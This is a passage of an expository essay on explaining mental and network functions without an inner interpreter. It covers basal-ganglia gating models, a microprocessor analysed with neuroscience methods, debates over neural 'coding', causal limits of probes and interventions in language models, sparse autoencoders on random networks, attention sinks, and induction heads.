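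Hazy and colleagues solve the timing problem with a signal modelled on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. At first, dopamine neurons fire when an animal receives a reward, but after repeated experience they fire when a reliable predictor of the reward appears. Early in the model's training, the gate sometimes opens for a 1 by chance. The 1 is then still active in its stripe when a correct press earns a reward, so the model can associate the stored digit with success. Eventually the dopamine signal comes as soon as the 1 appears, which is the right time to strengthen the connections between the 1 and the Go neurons that open the gate. When storing a distractor leads to errors, the signal drops, which strengthens the NoGo neurons instead.

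A widely used account of dopamine, temporal-difference learning, depends on predicting exactly when a reward will come. This works poorly in 1-2-AX because the order of the symbols is unpredictable. Hazy and colleagues instead use two linked mechanisms, each of which is essentially a "delta rule". Such a rule uses only subtraction, multiplication and addition to move a prediction part of the way towards the reward that arrived. If the prediction starts at 0, the reward is 1 and the rule closes a fifth of the gap each time, the prediction rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49.

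The model learned 1-2-AX purely by trial and error. A larger version performed a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. It also performed the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. It reproduced basic features of human performance, such as slower responses when the word and the ink conflict, though Hazy and colleagues had not yet tested it in detail.

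They also describe tests that compared an earlier, simpler gated model with weaker alternatives. The researchers trained the models on each task with only a fraction of the possible stimuli, such as 30 per cent, and then tested them on that task with stimuli that had appeared only in other tasks. Only the version with an intact prefrontal store and a working gate generalised significantly. This is good evidence that gating is useful for such a network, but it does not show that brains use the same design.

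### Putting the five questions to the gate

Unlike "executive" in 1974, "gate" names a definite operation. In the brain it would be a release from inhibition that lets a stripe hold new information, and in the model it is a calculation with learned connection strengths.

Describing the gate's operation, instead of saying that an executive "decides what to remember", adds a prediction. A learned gate should keep opening for letters that used to earn rewards even after the experimenter says they no longer matter, whereas we would expect an executive to drop them. Hazy and colleagues report an experiment in which healthy volunteers took a low dose of haloperidol, which increases the release of dopamine in short bursts. The volunteers became better at updating their memory with relevant letters, but had trouble ignoring those letters when they later became distractors.

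The gate also passes the test of whether a part needs the ability we set out to explain, since no Go neuron has to understand the task. But some of the intelligence comes from outside the network. The feedback comes from someone who knows the correct button for every symbol. That person is not another executive, because they do not have to know when a gate should open, but their feedback does contain the rules of the task. The designers also gave each object its own consistent input pattern, so the model never had to recognise a badly written A. In the larger version, they included inputs that can signal explicitly whether to store, ignore or recall something. On a task that uses those inputs, the network receives part of the answer about when to store.

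The biggest gap in the learned-gate models is the ability to follow instructions. A person can start the 1-2-AX task after a short explanation and a few practice rounds, whereas a monkey may need months of training for a new task. Hazy and colleagues admit that neural network models had needed an amount of training closer to the monkey's, or even more, and they call the source of the "smarts" that control the system perhaps the greatest mystery in the field. They hoped that a model trained on many simple operations could combine them to perform new tasks. Until a model can do this, it has replaced the executive only for well-practised tasks. *Cognitive Control*, a post on a philosophy website, argues more confidently that learned gates avoid a homunculus, but also notes that most models of control work on simple laboratory tasks and don't scale up to everyday activities such as making coffee.

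In *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) argue that much of psychology had merely replaced one homunculus with an army of them. Researchers had divided the executive into functions such as "updating", "shifting" and "inhibition" without explaining how any of them worked. Verbruggen and colleagues call this confusing tasks with mechanisms. In one common experiment, for example, people prepare to press a key and must stop if a signal appears. Someone may stop late because their inhibition is weak or because they were slow to notice the signal, but researchers usually took slow stopping as a sign of weak inhibition.

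PBWM largely escapes this criticism because it specifies how updating could happen. The criticism still applies to a researcher who sees activity in the basal ganglia during a memory task and says that "the gate opened", unless other evidence shows that the activity had that effect. The alternative that Verbruggen and colleagues propose is also incomplete. In their account, evidence for each possible action accumulates until one total reaches a threshold. If the total for eating a carrot rises by 4 at each step and the total for eating crisps rises by 3, the carrot reaches a threshold of 12 first. The two rates explain the choice, but they depend partly on the person's goals and rules, and how those arise and take effect still has to be explained.

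It is harder to establish that the brain uses such a gate than that the model does. The haloperidol result is causal evidence, since the drug changed how people updated their memories, but it does not show that the basal ganglia open and close a store. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* compares five models of working memory, and in one the basal ganglia are part of the loop that maintains the information instead of acting as a gate. That model and two of the gated ones can all simulate complex tasks, so we can't tell from successful performance which design is right. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* criticizes most models of this kind for concentrating on the basal ganglia and not treating the cortex as a structure that makes decisions.

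Studies of people have supported several of the model's predictions. Patients with Parkinson's disease have reduced dopamine, so Hazy and colleagues expected them to learn well from bad outcomes and poorly from good ones, and expected medication to reverse the pattern. As predicted, patients off medication learned more about which choices to avoid, and those on medication learned more about which choices led to good outcomes. This supports the proposed learning signal more than the memory gate, because the patients were learning to choose between options. The model also predicted that different parts of the prefrontal cortex would hold the digit and the letters in 1-2-AX. Brain imaging supported this and showed that the digit was held further forward than the letters. The model cannot explain that placement, because all of its stripes have the same access to information.

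Later studies test the gate more directly, though they have trouble isolating it. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* found that opening the gate slowed the build-up of evidence for a response, which fits PBWM, but noted that its measure might include the cost of switching between kinds of trial. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* used a task designed for selective gating, because the older N-back task mixes gating with many other processes. It reports evidence from brain recordings and modelling that similar computations control what enters memory, what leaves it and which movement a person makes. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* limits the gate's role by separating updating that needs a gate from updating that needs only attention.

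Not all researchers who accept the general approach think it has succeeded. Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues (2021) thought earlier models had not yet given an integrated and biologically plausible account of how a brain could learn to control its own working memory, so they built another network that learns to do this.

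## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

The evidence for a gate in the basal ganglia can't be checked against a plan of the brain, because nobody has one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's usual methods on the MOS 6502, a processor whose plan is known. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game console.

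An earlier team had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections. This made it possible to simulate the chip and record whether each of its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) was on or off at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds of each, while it started up.

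Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers, and converts it into signals that turn on the circuits needed to carry it out. It then stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this account the methods would recover.

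### Transistors that only one game needs

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after losing it. Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
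| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

A researcher who found that damage to a brain area abolished one ability and spared two others might name the area after that ability. By the same reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be called Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any one game.

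An invented fault shows how the mistake can arise. The chip adds in binary, so 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001. The last digits, 1 and 1, add up to 0 with 1 to carry. If a fault loses this carry, the chip gets 0110, which is 6, instead of 1000, which is 8. The fault doesn't affect 4 + 1, because 0100 + 0001 needs no carry. This carry occurs only when both numbers are odd. If Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers while starting up and Space Invaders doesn't, the fault stops only Donkey Kong from starting, though Space Invaders might still fail ten minutes later.

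Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program on the cartridge, which the experiment left untouched. Damaging a transistor stopped the game, which is sound causal evidence that the game needs that transistor under certain conditions, but it doesn't show what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording suggest that we would learn more from lesions if the chip performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, because we could then trace a failure to that operation.

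### Recordings that resemble a brain's

Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate changes with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel that the game had most recently drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five displayed in the paper is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They probably appear tuned because the games go through stages. If a transistor switches on more often during a stage with a dark screen, its activity will correlate with brightness even though it has no part in setting it.

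Analyzing the wiring gave similarly mixed results. An algorithm for classifying nerve cells divided the transistors in one region into several groups. One group made sense to an engineer, since its members hold a state between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected how the designers had connected them.

Jonas and Kording then looked for connections in the activity itself using Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. The method correctly indicated that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, influence the accumulator, another store on the chip. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. For Donkey Kong, it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

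When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings. The particular frequencies were by-products of the computation. They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were real but did little to explain how the processor handles information.

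The methods mostly missed the level between a transistor and a game, where an engineer would talk about adders and registers. Jonas and Kording think better theories would have helped, because researchers who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between brains and microprocessors are a reason for caution. Brains are noisy and work on many things in parallel, no engineer designed them, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one kind of component, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment a researcher can think of.

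This answer works better for some methods than for others. A processor sends very different tasks through the same few circuits, one instruction after another. If brain areas are more specialised, damaging an area is a better guide to its function than damaging a transistor is to the transistor's. Redundancy makes damage a worse guide, because another area may take over and hide what the damaged one did. The chip experiment therefore can't show that any particular lesion study of a brain is wrong. It is still strong evidence against the hope that enough data will produce understanding by itself, since Jonas and Kording had complete data.

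Researchers can record and change every number in an artificial network, as they can in the chip. But the chip's main advantage as a test is that someone already knows how it works, which isn't true of artificial networks.

### Who does the decoding?

The tuned transistors raise a problem that also affects brain scans. In the simplest decoding studies, people look at stripes that tilt one way or the other while a scanner measures activity in many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers train a classifier (a program that sorts the activity patterns into two groups) on some trials and test it on the rest. If it identifies the tilt better than chance, the activity contains information about the tilt.

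Many researchers then infer that the activity *represents* the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know which information the classifier used. In the human primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same tilt form columns about 2 millimetres wide. A typical voxel is wider than a column, so it is not fully clear why the classifier succeeds. It may exploit slightly uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Some of these would be artefacts of the measurement rather than the brain's own way of representing tilt.

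Most cells in an area called MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet classifiers decode motion better from the primary visual cortex. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly identify the primary visual cortex as the one specialized for motion.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Twelve is 1100 in binary, which has no tens digit. But each number has only one form in each system, so a program can learn to translate between them. Successful decoding therefore does not show which system a brain or machine uses.

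The neuroscientist Romain Brette traces the problem to the word "code". He criticised it in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) and answered his critics in *Neural coding* (2019). Saying that a neuron encodes a stimulus is harmless if it means only that the two were correlated in an experiment. Brette objects when the brain is then supposed to "read" or "decode" the result. Experimenters can decode it because they chose the stimuli, but the brain has only its own activity, so such a theory implicitly puts the researcher inside the brain as the reader.

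Two of the critics, Schultz and Gava, proposed that the neural code is the set of rules that neurons obey. But they did not accept that spiking cells in the heart encode running speed, although those cells fire faster when a person runs faster. Brette points out that their definition doesn't explain what is wrong with that claim. Someone with a pulse monitor could roughly estimate a runner's speed, but that doesn't mean the heart uses an estimate of speed to do anything.

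Mirski and Bickhard, whom Brette quotes with approval, connect this to the homunculus. They argue that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows the code and what it stands for, which leads to the same regress as a viewer inside the head.

De Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers too often study what they themselves can decode, and proposed asking what the brain could decode instead. Brette thinks this is the same metaphor, because a brain doesn't turn its activity back into a description of the stimulus. He is right about the word "decode", but researchers can ask the question without it: which differences in one group of neurons change what the next group does? No part of the brain has to understand a code for this to have an answer, just as no Go neuron in PBWM has to understand the task. The answer doesn't depend on an observer either, though the label researchers give those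 differences might, because the next neurons may respond to something that merely accompanies the tilt.

Gallistel defended coding more boldly. Some animals navigate by the sun, and he argued that their brains must subtract the sun's direction from the desired course and must therefore encode both angles. His claim might be true, but the network that adds by Fourier transforms shows why it needs evidence from inside the animal.

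Garson defended the coding metaphor on historical grounds. He argued that in the early twentieth century it led the physiologist Adrian to ask how nerve signals relate to sensations, and so to discover that firing rates rise with the strength of a stimulus. Brette replies that scientists study the relation between air pressure and rain without calling it a code. His example shows that Adrian could have asked his question without the metaphor, but it doesn't show that he would have. Brette does accept the term "coding" for the optic nerve, where signals from the whole visual field must pass through a narrow channel.

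The dispute also reached artificial intelligence. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argued that the coding metaphor is an insufficient guide for building a system that learns to achieve goals in a changing world. They may well be right, but people who study a finished network still need to know what information its activations contain and whether the network uses that information.

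### A property that the next layer ignores

Suppose a tiny network chooses between "has" and "have". Two of its activations depend on the sentence's subject, which counts as +1 if singular and −1 if plural, and on its tone, which counts as +1 if formal and −1 if informal. The first activation is the subject's value plus the tone's, and the second is the subject's value minus the tone's. The next layer adds the two activations and chooses "has" if the total is positive.

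| Sentence | First activation | Second activation | Next layer (sum) | Probe (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, formal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Singular, informal | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Plural, formal | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Plural, informal | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first identifies the tone every time. Both activations change with the tone, but the changes cancel out when the next layer adds them, so the tone never affects the verb. If no other layer uses these activations, only the probe responds to the tone.

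In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on a different weakness of probes. A powerful probe may learn so much from its own training that its success is weak evidence about the network. In what they called a control task, they gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 92 per cent, while another scores 93 per cent and 60 per cent. The second probe is better evidence that the activations make parts of speech easy to find, because the first can apparently memorise even arbitrary labels.

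Control tasks are useful for judging probes, but they can't show whether the network uses what a probe finds. The probe in the table only subtracts one number from another, so it can memorise almost nothing, but the network still doesn't use the tone.

To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change something in it. In the first sentence, changing the activations from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2 makes the formal tone informal. The sum remains 2, and the verb correctly stays the same.

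If the researcher instead replaces only the first activation, the two activations become 0 and 0, and their sum falls from 2 to 0. This replacement also erases the information about the subject, and it produces a pair of activations that none of the four sentences can produce. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the tone affects the verb. An intervention can give a misleading answer if it changes more than the property in question.

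### What an intervention can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers claim about language models with what their experiments can support. It uses three levels of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: which things occur together, what happens on average when someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

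Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer helps produce them, because something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, then the activations affect refusal on the prompts the researchers tried. But that result doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against a new way of tricking the model.

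A successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to shift the output. It doesn't show that the model needs the component, because other parts may do the same job. In GPT-2, some heads take over after an ablation, and researchers call them "backup" heads. Steering has a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues describe a direction that makes a model more polite as a control handle, which the model may not use when it is polite without steering.

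The third level of claim is about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused one particular prompt if a component had been missing. Joshi and colleagues think such claims are largely unverifiable without further assumptions. Unlike with a patient, a researcher can run exactly the same prompt on a network twice, with and without the component. Deciding what should stay fixed between the runs is harder, because later layers may react to the change.

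Agent words make it easier to claim too much. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They don't conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable. They judged many claims by verbs such as "encodes", so the figure depends on how strongly one reads those verbs. Some authors may use them only as conventional terms for a correlation.

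Joshi and colleagues also discuss a more practical view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025), that researchers should judge a method by whether it succeeds at well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task is informative about others only if the method has picked up something that carries over. Both sides have a point. If an engineer needs to detect refusals, a probe may be good enough even if the model never uses what the probe detects, as long as someone keeps checking it on new prompts. But the probe's usefulness doesn't establish that the model represents refusal.

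### Convincing features in a random network

One way to test whether a method detects something a network has learned is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, a popular way of finding features, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each vector of activations from a few directions on a long list. In the main experiments, the list was 64 times as long as the vector, and the autoencoder used only 32 directions at once.

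Researchers usually have a language model describe the thousands of directions. The model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes a description, such as "words about painting". To score the description, researchers give it to a language model along with passages in which certain words are marked, and ask whether the marks match the places where the direction was active. The model can do this easily if the description is good.

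Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. But the scores fell close to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the scoring method can detect some kinds of nonsense.

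A random network has learned nothing, but it multiplies its inputs by the same random numbers every time, so the word "report" can still leave a recognisable pattern in its activations. The description "active on the word 'report'" may then be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that directions from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, directions in later layers were less tied to individual tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract.

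The result means that a high average score is poor evidence that a network has *learned* the concepts in the descriptions. Joshi and colleagues cite this study and another from 2025, by Méloux and colleagues, when they warn that good scores may reflect structure no more meaningful than a random baseline. The result does not mean that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The trained version of the smallest model scored clearly better than the randomised one, and earlier research on one-layer transformers had also found a difference. Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can randomise them to make this comparison, which neuroscientists can't do with the connections of a brain.

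### Five questions about "encodes"

In "this transistor encodes brightness", "encodes" means that two measurements rise and fall together, not that the chip performs an operation called encoding. But the word also implies that changing the transistor would change the brightness and that the pattern would continue in another game, which a plain description of the correlation would not. The correlation alone doesn't support either prediction.

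The tiny network's next layer "reads" the subject by adding two numbers, so the network needs no inner interpreter. Nobody has identified anything in the chip that reads brightness from the tuned transistors.

A probe can find both the subject and the tone in the tiny network, but they differ in whether the network uses them. The same question applies to the words researchers read from a language model's "J-space", a set of activation patterns that make the model more likely to output particular tokens. Reading a word there does not by itself show that the model's later steps depend on it.

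Jonas and Kording could check several predictions based on brains against the chip's design. The clock signals were real, but the apparent cell types and the supposed specialisation for one game were not. Since a processor can produce tuning curves and rhythms like a brain's, finding them in an artificial network would be weak evidence that it works like a brain.

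## Attention heads that "look for" and "read"

Engineers wrote the formula for an attention head and training only fills in the numbers, so researchers don't have to infer the head's operation from recordings. They still describe heads in the language of searching and sending messages. The formula itself has "queries" and "keys", as if each word in a text asked a question and the earlier words offered answers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a "communication channel" that layers "read" from and "write" to, and says that a head's fundamental action is to move information.

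### What sets the weights and what they multiply

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To score an earlier position, it multiplies the matching numbers in the current position's query and the earlier position's key, adds up the results (the dot product), and divides by √d, where d is how many numbers a key contains. A query of 2, 1, 0, 1 and a key of 1, 1, 3, 1 have a dot product of 4, so the score is 4 / √4 = 2. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with d.

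To turn the scores into weights, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by an output matrix. If Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and W is the output matrix, the whole computation (apart from leaving out later positions) is:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V W

Here is a head at work on three tokens, with values that are single numbers.

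| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |

The output is 0.575. Because each value is a single number, the output matrix is a fixed direction, and the head adds 0.575 times that direction to the residual stream.

Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine what each weighted token contributes. Elhage and colleagues show this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model that has only attention layers, record its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens.

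The separation also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". At the word "in", the head gives weight to the earlier "keep", which raises the scores for both "mind" and "bay". The same happens at the word "at". The head therefore makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely too, and Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. We would not expect these errors if we thought of the head as looking up a phrase.

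### A token that takes the weight and adds nothing

If a fourth token with a score of 5 and a value of 0 comes before the other three, it gets 0.930 of the weight. The weights on the other three tokens keep their proportions but now sum to 0.070, and the output falls from 0.575 to 0.040.

The first token adds nothing to the head's output, and its only effect is to shrink the other tokens' contributions to about a fourteenth. Someone who saw only the attention weights would probably miss this and say that the head was looking for the first token and had found it.

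Real models constantly direct much of their attention to the first token, a phenomenon that *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named the "attention sink". In texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token, in every layer except the lowest two. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker that opens the text. That marker is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular prompt.

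*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the sink's high score to a few early feed-forward blocks that give certain tokens enormous activations. The rescaling step before the next block turns these activations into nearly the same vector whatever the token was, so the resulting key hardly varies between prompts, and the high score doesn't come from a match with the token's content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares the first token's key to a bias, a fixed amount that a network adds regardless of its input, and reports that the token's value vector is unusually small.

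*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) proposes a measure that takes the values into account. It multiplies a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector relative to the output vector, and by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In the example with three tokens, this gives 1.157, 0 and −0.157, which add up to one. Adding the sink does not change these numbers, and the sink gets zero.

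Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by setting the values of the tokens that each measure ranked highest (or lowest) to zero and recording how much worse four language models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. The sinks were not the only reason, because the main comparison did not set their values to zero.

A token can contribute zero and still affect the output. In the example, setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, because it was already zero, but deleting the token raises the output from 0.040 to 0.575. Researchers could describe either experiment as "ablating the first token" and reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they ran.

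The second kind of removal can happen in systems that save memory by keeping only a sliding window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that a model's predictions get worse by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens drop out of the window, and recover if the system keeps just four of them.

The first kind has given different results in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines image sinks in models that process both images and text. In model families where every layer can attend to the whole input, these sinks took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, where some layers can attend only to a limited window,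 the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing their contribution changed the direction a great deal. A researcher could not have distinguished these cases from the attention weights alone.

### Why models learn sinks

The usual explanation is that a head's softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head's output would not be useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the sink as a "numerical reservoir" for the excess.

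*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for one task. Each sequence contains a trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the opening marker, and at every other position it must output zero. A single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly has to put nearly all of its attention weight on the marker at every position except the trigger.

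The proof works by contradiction. If an ordinary token received substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero, its value would have to be close to zero, but that would also erase the token from the average at the trigger. Only the marker can receive the weight without this problem, because it has no content to preserve. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position.

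Ran-Milo also proved that attention can solve the task without a sink if softmax is replaced with a function that sets negative scores to zero. The weights then need not add up to one, so a head can give no weight to anything. Small models trained with each function behaved as the theorems predicted. For this task, then, the sink results from using softmax and isn't evidence of what the head was "looking for".

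Barbero and colleagues describe a similar head in Gemma 7B. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its attention weight on the opening marker, which has the shortest value vector of all. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement.

Every attention layer mixes vectors from different positions, and after enough mixing the vectors may become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many heads that add almost nothing helps a model because sinks slow this mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker.

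The theory predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rose from 46 per cent in the smallest model to 78 per cent in the largest. The three models may differ in other ways too, so the better evidence comes from small models that the researchers trained on equal amounts of text. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches developed many. The theory is compatible with Ran-Milo's, which explains why a softmax head needs a sink to contribute almost nothing to the output, but not why so many heads should do this.

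In one experiment, the researchers took the marker away from a model trained only on texts that began with it. The model lost its sink, and its prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The missing sink may not be the only cause of the higher error, because the training data had included no texts without the marker. Another model, trained without a marker fixed in first place, formed a weaker sink on whatever token came first and had a normal error.

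Position therefore matters more than the marker. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself. But being first doesn't always make a token a sink. According to *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), none of five models formed a sink on a sequence that repeated a single token. Inserting one different token produced a strong sink in Llama-2-7B and a weaker one in Qwen2-7B, but almost none in Pythia-1B. A likely reason is that the first token stands out because its vector has not mixed with any others, and mixing makes no difference when all the tokens are identical.

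Designers can give a head other ways to add nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a gate on the head's output, which removes the reason for a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of a built-in sink, a learned parameter that can absorb attention weight in place of a real token. Some heads used it, but in others the first token still served as the sink. This is weak evidence against the softmax explanation, since a head could put its spare weight on either one.

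Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are "passive", with a value near zero, or "active", with a value that cancels part of what the other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information, because the first token's value tends to point the opposite way from the others. If the sink in the example had a value of −0.04 instead of 0, the output would be 0.003 instead of 0.040. A third proposal is that a model stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. In an ordinary language model, a sink at the first token can't store information about the rest of the text, because nothing from later positions reaches it.

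### Induction heads

The phrase "looks for" best fits the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They write that such heads "search over the context for previous examples of the present token" and copy the token that followed. After "Maria Silva arrived. Maria", the head makes "Silva" more likely.

It takes two heads, one in each layer. The first-layer head gives most of its weight to the previous position and adds an encoded copy of that position's token to the current position's vector, so the vector at "Silva" records that "Maria" came just before it. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from these copies and its query from the current token, so the attention score is high wherever the two match. Its value and output matrices then raise the output score of the token at the matching position.

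The table uses invented scores of 6 for a match, 3 for the opening marker and 0 for anything else. It leaves out the full stop. The last column shows the weights if the final word is "Joan", which has not appeared before.

| Token | Record of the previous token | Score for final "Maria" | Weight | Weight if the final word is "Joan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | none | 3 | 0.047 | 0.834 |
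| Maria | opening marker | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Silva | Maria | 6 | 0.946 | 0.042 |
| arrived | Silva | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Final word | arrived | 0 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

When nothing matches, most of the weight goes to the opening marker. Elhage and colleagues call this a "resting position" and note that the value there is small, so the head adds little.

Here "looks for" describes a testable rule, which is to give weight to a position if the token before it is the same as the current token. Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though patterns in which words usually follow one another could not have helped. The researchers also examined the learned matrices. If the rule is right, one matrix should match tokens with themselves and another should raise the score of the token the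 head attends to. All the induction heads were at the extreme end of a summary statistic for both properties, though Elhage and colleagues concede that the statistic is strong evidence of copying, not proof.

Describing the induction head as searching is still inaccurate in one detail. A person would find the earlier "Maria" first and then look at the next word. The head attends directly to that next word and gives the earlier "Maria" almost no weight. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes some heads as searching for the earlier token and others as attending to the one after it. But in the circuit that Elhage and colleagues describe, the first-layer head copies the previous token at every position, whether or not any word repeats, so it isn't searching for anything. Its purpose can't be determined from its weights alone.

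The rule is also a simplification. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software error and found that two of their induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that induction heads are only one component of an explanation. A full account would also have to cover how the model identifies a repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction.

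### Attention in people

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a typical experiment, people keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue shows them where to expect a faint pattern. They do worse if the pattern appears somewhere else. Neurons that respond to the cued place typically fire 20 to 30 per cent more, although the image on the retina is the same. People also select things one after another by moving their eyes several times a second. They tend not to look back at places they have just inspected, which requires some memory of where they have looked.

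Softmax weights are a limited resource only in the sense that giving more to one token leaves less for the rest. A standard head still computes a key, a value and a score for every earlier position, including those that end up with a weight of 0.002, so giving a token little weight saves no computation. The head can compute all of these scores at once, and so can the other heads in the layer. Each new token that the model generates brings a new set of weights, but nothing in the formula lowers a token's weight because the head has just given it a high one.

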